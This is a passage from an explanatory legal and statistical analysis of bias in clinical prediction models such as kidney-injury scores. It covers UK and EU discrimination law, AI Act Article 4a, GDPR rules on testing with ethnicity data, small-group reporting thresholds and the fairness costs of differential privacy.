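The sex terms are easy to defend. Women have less muscle on average and therefore produce less creatinine, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. A formula without those terms would miss disease in women. Recital 12 of the 2004 directive fits this case well, and a trust in Great Britain could make the same argument, because the Equality Act compares only people whose circumstances don't differ materially.

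The ethnicity multiplier is much harder to defend. It came from American data, where Black participants had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak. "Black" also covers people with very different ancestries and bodies, and the formula didn't specify how to treat someone with one Black parent. In 2021 researchers in London found that the formula was more accurate for their Black patients without the multiplier, and NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, stopped recommending the adjustment. The man in the last row would have had his disease missed because of his ethnicity, which looks like direct race discrimination, and a trust can't justify that.

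Removing ethnicity also has disadvantages. In 2021, American researchers published a version of the formula without ethnicity and found that it slightly underestimated kidney function in Black participants and slightly overestimated it in others. An underestimate can lead to a lower dose of chemotherapy or stop someone donating a kidney. Adding cystatin C made the formula more accurate without using race, which suggests that the best solution is often to measure what ethnicity stood in for.

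Using ethnicity as an input can also help the patients it identifies. QRISK3, which GPs in England use to estimate the risk of heart attacks and strokes, includes it partly because South Asian patients have a higher risk than their other risk factors suggest. Without it, GPs would offer treatment to fewer of them. A white patient with a lower score could claim direct discrimination, but the trust would answer that his actual risk is lower, so the two cases aren't comparable. No court in either country seems to have decided the point. Ethnicity is safest as an input when good data from local patients show a real difference, no practical measurement can replace it, and using it doesn't make care worse for the group it identifies.

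The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If the kidney model gives older women a risk of 12% when their real risk is 15%, the trust can correct their scores so that patients with the same risk get the same treatment. Keeping accurate scores but alerting doctors at 12% for women and 15% for men, to equalise the share of missed injuries, is legally riskier. A man with a 13% risk would get no alert because of his sex, while a woman with the same risk would get one. The Equality Act and the Race Equality Directive both permit proportionate positive action to overcome a disadvantage, but that exception may not cover different alert thresholds.

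### A patient's claim

Suppose a 62-year-old Black man goes into hospital in Leeds in 2027. The software scores him at 9%, no alert appears, and his kidneys fail. He suspects that the software works worse for Black patients.

The patient can see only his own case, which makes it hard to show that the model disadvantages his group. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* makes the same point about online shoppers, who may discover that they paid more but can't tell that their ethnic group pays more in general. The patient can get some evidence before suing. A subject access request should produce his score and the data behind it. A freedom of information request might produce the trust's equality assessment, the instructions for use and any results by ethnic group. If the trust never made such an assessment, that alone suggests a breach of the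 duty in *Bridges*.

He must then show that the model disadvantages Black patients as a group. Suppose the trust's records cover 1,000 white patients and 40 Black patients who had kidney injuries, and the model missed 380 (38%) of the white patients and 22 (55%) of the Black patients. With only 40 Black patients, their true miss rate could plausibly be between 40% and 69%, so the evidence of a gap is reasonable but not strong. If the records covered only 20 Black patients and the model had missed 11, the range would be 34% to 74%, which is consistent with no gap. He may need results from several hospitals, or a new test on the training records.

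A court can order the trust, the company or the university to disclose relevant documents it holds. If the new test has to run inside the secure research environment, a judge could receive any counts too small to publish, in confidence.

Once the claimant has shown the practice, the gap between groups and his own disadvantage, the trust must justify its use of the model. It could point to the injuries the model detected. The claimant could answer that a cheap extra blood test would have closed the gap, or that the trust ignored a warning. The more carefully the trust had investigated, the stronger its defence would be.

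Even if he wins that argument, he might not receive much money. In every 100 Black patients with an injury, the model misses 55. If it worked as well for them as for white patients, it would miss 38, catching only 17 of the 55, or 31%. He must show that he would probably have been one of those 17, which group statistics can't establish. An expert would need to run a corrected model on his own record, for example one that uses an earlier blood test the software left out. He would then have to prove that an alert would have saved his kidneys. Without that evidence he could still get a declaration and compensation for injury to feelings, but not for his dialysis. He must normally start a discrimination claim within six months, whereas patients have three years to sue for negligence.

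His claim would be against the trust, because the company doesn't itself provide the service to patients. The company could still face the negligence and product liability claims described earlier.

In Dublin, the patient would complain to the Workplace Relations Commission, which can award at most €15,000 under the Equal Status Acts. That is a weak deterrent when someone has lost their kidneys, although the Race Equality Directive requires penalties to be effective and dissuasive. The Directive is more helpful on proof. It moves the burden to the hospital once a patient establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and its recitals allow national rules to accept statistics as evidence.

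Two older CJEU judgments about employment might also help a patient who alleges discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that an employer whose pay system lacked all transparency had to prove that it didn't discriminate, once women had shown that they earned less than men on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the winning candidate's file, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. The patient could argue by analogy that a hospital shouldn't benefit from using software that nobody can inspect.

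All this evidence depends on hospitals recording their patients' ethnicity. If staff left that field blank for a third of patients, or the university removed it to protect privacy before training the model, it may be impossible to tell whether the gap exists.

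## Which data may be used to test and correct bias?

A tester needs each patient's score, whether an injury followed, and the patient's group to find out whether the kidney model misses more injuries in one group than in another. Age and sex are in almost every record, and the GDPR gives them no extra protection. Ethnicity and disability are special category data, which can be used only under a condition in Article 9. Many records lack them, and researchers sometimes remove them before training because the GDPR requires controllers to use no more data than they need, but a team that applies this rule too strictly can't test its model for bias.

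### Gaps and errors in the records

England has better ethnicity data than most of Europe, but many GP records still lack it. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* reports a recorded ethnicity for 78.2% of 25.1 million patients, or 92.5% with hospital data added. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* reports 83.3% and 93.9% for England. The people without a recorded ethnicity were younger, more often male and had fewer illnesses, perhaps because they seldom see a doctor. Such people are also less likely to have an earlier creatinine result, so the model may work worst for patients with no recorded ethnicity.

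Recorded ethnicity can also be wrong. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* compares four NHS sources with the 2021 census, in which people state their own ethnicity. The sources matched the census for at least 96% of White British people and at least 80% of Chinese people, but for no more than 75% of people in the Mixed category and no more than 71% in the Other category.

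Random errors of this kind usually make bias look smaller. Suppose the model misses 60% of injuries in people of mixed ethnicity and 40% in everyone else. If a quarter of the patients recorded as Mixed belong to other groups, the measured miss rate for the Mixed group will be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and the gap will appear to be 15 points instead of 20.

Many EU countries don't routinely record ethnicity in health data. Researchers in France and Germany often use country of birth or nationality, which misses the children and grandchildren of immigrants. Ireland's census asks about ethnicity, but its hospitals have recorded it incompletely.

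Disability bias is even harder to test for, because records list diagnoses, while the legal definition depends on how a condition affects daily life. Inferring a patient's ethnicity from their surname doesn't avoid the GDPR's rules on special category data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that information indirectly revealing a sensitive fact is itself special category data.

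### What Article 4a allows

Article 4a of the AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use special category data to detect and correct bias, as far as "strictly necessary". The European Parliament and Council describe this work in recital 9 as a substantial public interest. That is one of the grounds on which Article 9 of the GDPR allows a law to permit the use of special category data, and Article 4a is such a law. The provider must still meet its other GDPR duties, including the need for a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act* treats as a separate question.

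Six conditions apply:

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the company might do for the kidney model |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | Explain why published totals and invented records wouldn't reveal the gap |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace identifiers with codes, and keep the ethnicity column away from the sales team |
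| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Name the testers, bind them to confidentiality and log every time someone opens the data |
| (d) No access by other parties | Keep the records where they are and move the test |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date and log the deletion |
| (f) Reasons in the record of processing | Write down why it needed ethnicity and why nothing else would do |

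*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same conditions into questions for employers, several of which also suit hospitals and manufacturers, such as whether the logs would reveal unauthorised viewing and whether anyone could verify a deletion. Re-using the data for another purpose is the clearest breach. In an example from *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), a firm collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses them for something else, which would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

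A clinical model will often meet condition (a). Software that generates synthetic patients can only reproduce patterns it found in real ones. If it learned little about Black patients with kidney injuries, its synthetic patients won't show how the model performs for that group, and checking whether it learned enough requires the real records. Anonymous totals would be enough, however, if a hospital had already tested the same version of the model on similar patients.

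There is no official guidance yet on how much evidence a provider needs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which discusses the Act as a proposal, warns that letting providers decide what is necessary could lead to inconsistent use and weaker data protection. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. The guidelines will cover bias detection and include concrete examples, according to *A view from Brussels* (2026) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

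Deleting test data is a problem when the company refits its model every year, because it needs test data to check each new version, and a regulator may want to repeat an old test. A practical solution is to delete the copy made for the test but keep the program and the rules for selecting patients. The hospital can then rebuild the test set from its own records, which include ethnicity.

### The narrower rule it replaced

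Article 4a replaced Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 10(5) was due to start with the high-risk duties, but the 2026 amendment deleted it on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied, so nobody ever relied on it. Article 4a already applies, so the kidney model's company can look for bias now instead of waiting until August 2028.

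Article 4a(2) also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, use sensitive data to look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The Dublin hospital can therefore test the company's model on its own patients' data. It could also test a model it built itself, even though such a model probably isn't high-risk. Article 4a(2) doesn't require testing, but discrimination law gives hospitals a good reason to do it.

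The safeguards took longer to settle. The Commission's 2021 proposal required "appropriate" safeguards, including technical limits on re-use and privacy-preserving measures such as pseudonymisation. In slides published by the French data protection regulator, CNIL (2023), the Dutch legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum asked who would decide what was appropriate. The Parliament's May 2023 text made pseudonymisation compulsory, required documentation of why using the data was necessary, and banned passing the data to third parties.

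In November 2025 the Commission proposed weakening the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) recommended strict necessity for everyone, and the final text adopted that standard. The EDPB and EDPS also said that data protection authorities, more than AI regulators, should supervise this use of data.

### When a university, a company and a hospital test together

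Condition (d) prohibits other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Suppose the university has the English records, the Dublin hospital has its own patients' outcomes, and the company has the legal duty to find bias. Condition (d) appears to forbid the university and the hospital from sending their data to the company.

The Act doesn't define "other parties". The GDPR's definition of "third party" leaves out processors, and the same approach here would let the company use a cloud host that acts only on the company's instructions. A stricter reading would rule out the cloud host too. Under either reading, the hospital can't hand over its patients' records for a test under Article 4a, because it is a separate controller.

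Condition (d) also obstructs a method meant to protect privacy. *Fairness versus privacy* describes a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, that holds the sensitive data, runs the bias analysis and shares only the results. A company that sent its patients' ethnicity data to such a body would seem to breach the condition. The company could instead send its model to a body that already holds the data lawfully.

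The partners can do the same thing among themselves. They first agree what counts as a kidney injury, which ethnic categories to use and what score triggers an alert. The company then sends its test program to the university, which runs it inside the secure research environment, and to the hospital, which runs it on its own computers. Both return totals, which the company adds up. Recital 69 of the AI Act encourages bringing algorithms to the data in this way.

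Correcting a bias is harder than testing for it, because the company may need to refit the model on individual records. The university can refit it inside its environment, but if the hospital adjusts the model itself, it risks taking on the provider's duties. The hospital could calculate how its patients' records would change the parameters and send the company only those changes. These changes can also reveal information about patients, so they need the same checks as a finished model.

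### Other legal routes

Article 4a is an EU rule, so it gives no permission under the UK GDPR. An English company that tests English records to satisfy the EU's AI Act needs a condition from UK law. Several conditions could apply in either system:

| Condition in Article 9 of the GDPR | Who could use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A team that recruits volunteers for a test | Volunteers may differ from other patients |
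| Providing and managing healthcare | A hospital that checks the quality of its own care | Someone bound by professional secrecy must be responsible |
| Public health, including the safety of medical devices | A manufacturer that monitors its product after sale | Needs a basis in law with specific safeguards |
| Research and statistics | The university | The work must be genuine research or statistics, with safeguards |
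| Substantial public interest | In the EU, anyone who meets Article 4a; in the UK, anyone who meets the equality-monitoring condition | The conditions in each law |

The equality-monitoring condition in Schedule 1 to the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows a controller to use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether groups receive equal treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining equality. The controller can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and can't rely on the condition if the work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing, and it needs a policy document that explains how it complies.

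This condition suits a Leeds audit of missed kidney injuries by ethnic group, but it may not cover all the data. Read literally, it allows health data to be used only to compare people in different states of health, so it covers the patients' ethnicity but not their kidney injuries. The trust should therefore also rely on the healthcare condition for the injury data.

The UK condition also gives weaker support than Article 4a for correcting bias. The UK condition clearly covers finding a gap, but less clearly covers refitting a model with ethnicity in the training data. It can't justify using ethnicity as an input when the model scores a patient, because of the ban on individual decisions.

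Article 4a is worded as a permission, which suggests that EU providers can avoid condition (d) by relying on the research condition instead. But the amended Article 10 lists Article 4a(1) among the criteria that high-risk data sets must meet, so from August 2028 a regulator could argue that the six conditions apply to every provider's bias test. A provider of a clinical model might then have to delete its whole test set, because all of it is health data. The permissive reading seems better, but a cautious provider would meet the conditions anyway.

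### When a group is too small to report

Suppose the 40,000 held-back records include 60 patients from a small ethnic group. Six had a kidney injury, and the model missed four of them, a miss rate of 67%. A common formula for the 95% interval around a rate p from n cases, with z = 1.96, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the model misses four of the six patients in a group, the estimated range for its true miss rate is 30% to 90%. The model could be working better for this group than for white patients, of whom it misses 38%, or it could be missing nearly everyone in the group. If the true rate were 38%, four or more misses out of six would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Among ten groups of this size with that same true rate, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one looked this bad.

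The figure may not be allowed out of the secure environment. Staff at many such environments withhold any count below a threshold, often 10, which would remove the counts of six injuries, four misses and two successes. They would also have to withhold the count of 54 patients without an injury, because anyone could subtract it from the total of 60 to find the number of injuries.

This table would reveal little, since knowing that someone belongs to the group would suggest only a one-in-ten chance that she had an injury. The rule is meant for tables that reveal more, like the table of centenarians described earlier. In some UK environments, the threshold is a rule of thumb and staff can approve exceptions, so the team should ask for one.

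Pooling results across hospitals is the only remedy that strengthens the evidence. Suppose four hospitals each test the model in this group, and it misses 4, 7, 5 and 8 injuries. None of them can release its count, but they can add the counts up. The first hospital adds a secret random number, say 500, to its 4 and passes on 504. The second adds 7 and passes on 511, the third adds 5 and passes on 516, and the fourth adds 8 and returns 524 to the first. The first then subtracts 500 and announces 24. Each hospital's count stays hidden from the others unless the hospitals on either side of it share the totals they sent or received.

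The same method gives 6, 11, 9 and 12 injuries at the four hospitals, or 38 in total. The model missed 24 of them (63%, with a range of 47% to 77%). Every total now passes the threshold, and the range no longer includes 38%, so the gap is probably real. But a pooled figure can hide poor performance at one hospital, and its accuracy depends on how well each hospital codes ethnicity.

**Testing inside the environment** lets approved researchers and inspectors see the exact counts. They can release a written finding, for example that the model may miss more injuries in this group but the numbers are too small to be sure. This is cheap and quick, but outsiders have to trust the people who saw the figures, and six cases are still too few for a firm conclusion.

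Reporting a range shows the uncertainty more openly, but it can reveal the counts. Anyone with the formula can work out that a range of 30.0% to 90.3% means 4 out of 6. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points helps only slightly, because the rounded range could also mean 5 out of 8.

Pooling data is therefore worth the effort where several hospitals use the same model. Where pooling isn't possible, the instructions for use should say that too few patients were available to test the model on that group. Otherwise, doctors could assume that it works for them.

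### Does privacy noise harm small groups more?

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each person's contribution, distorts statistics about small groups more than those about large ones. If a hospital publishes how many patients in a group had an injury, with enough noise for ε = 1, the noise changes the count by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases. Noise within that range could put the reported rate anywhere from 5% to 15% for a group of 60 patients with 6 injuries, but only between 9.98% and 10.02% for a group of 16,000 patients with 1,600 injuries.

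Differentially private training has a similar effect on a model. The program limits how far any one patient's data can move the parameters, then adds noise that is no smaller for small groups. The limit most reduces the influence of patients whom the model predicts badly, who often come from groups with few records.

Experiments mostly support this. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training reduced the accuracy of image classifiers more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. In 2021 Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that private models trained on chest X-rays and intensive care records lost a lot of accuracy, and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions.

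A larger 2024 study by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues was more reassuring. They trained private models on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. The models were less accurate than ordinary ones, but the noise added for privacy mostly didn't widen the gaps by age or sex. There were signs, however, that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups. Groups defined by age or sex are large in a dataset of that size, so this result is weak evidence about an ethnic group with 60 patients.

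A developer can check whether noise added to protect privacy widens the gaps between groups by training the model with and without it and comparing each group's miss rate inside the secure environment. If the noise does widen a gap, it may be fairer to release a model trained without noise to a few hospitals under contract, provided the law allows this. However, small groups are often the most exposed to privacy attacks.

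### What a dataset's documentation should say

A company that buys a model can't judge any of this unless the people who assembled the data recorded what was missing. STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, published 29 voluntary recommendations on the subject in December 2024, after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Most cover how to document health datasets, and the rest cover how developers should use them.

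They ask dataset owners to explain where the data came from and why someone collected them, which groups are present or missing, how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and what errors or biases are likely. Developers should decide in advance which groups could be at risk, report performance for each and say where the data are too thin to judge. With invented figures, a statement for the kidney records might read:

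The dataset covers 200,000 adults admitted to hospitals in England and records ethnicity for 186,000 of them (93%). We do not know whether patients or staff chose the category. Patients with no recorded ethnicity were younger and had fewer earlier blood tests. Staff measured creatinine in 91% of White patients and 84% of Black patients, so the data probably miss some kidney injuries in Black patients. The dataset does not record disability. In the test data, three ethnic groups had fewer than 10 kidney injuries each, so we could not measure how well a model works for them.

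The last sentence would pass most release checks because it gives no exact count below 10. The Dublin hospital would also learn from it that it needs to test the model itself if many of its patients belong to those three groups.
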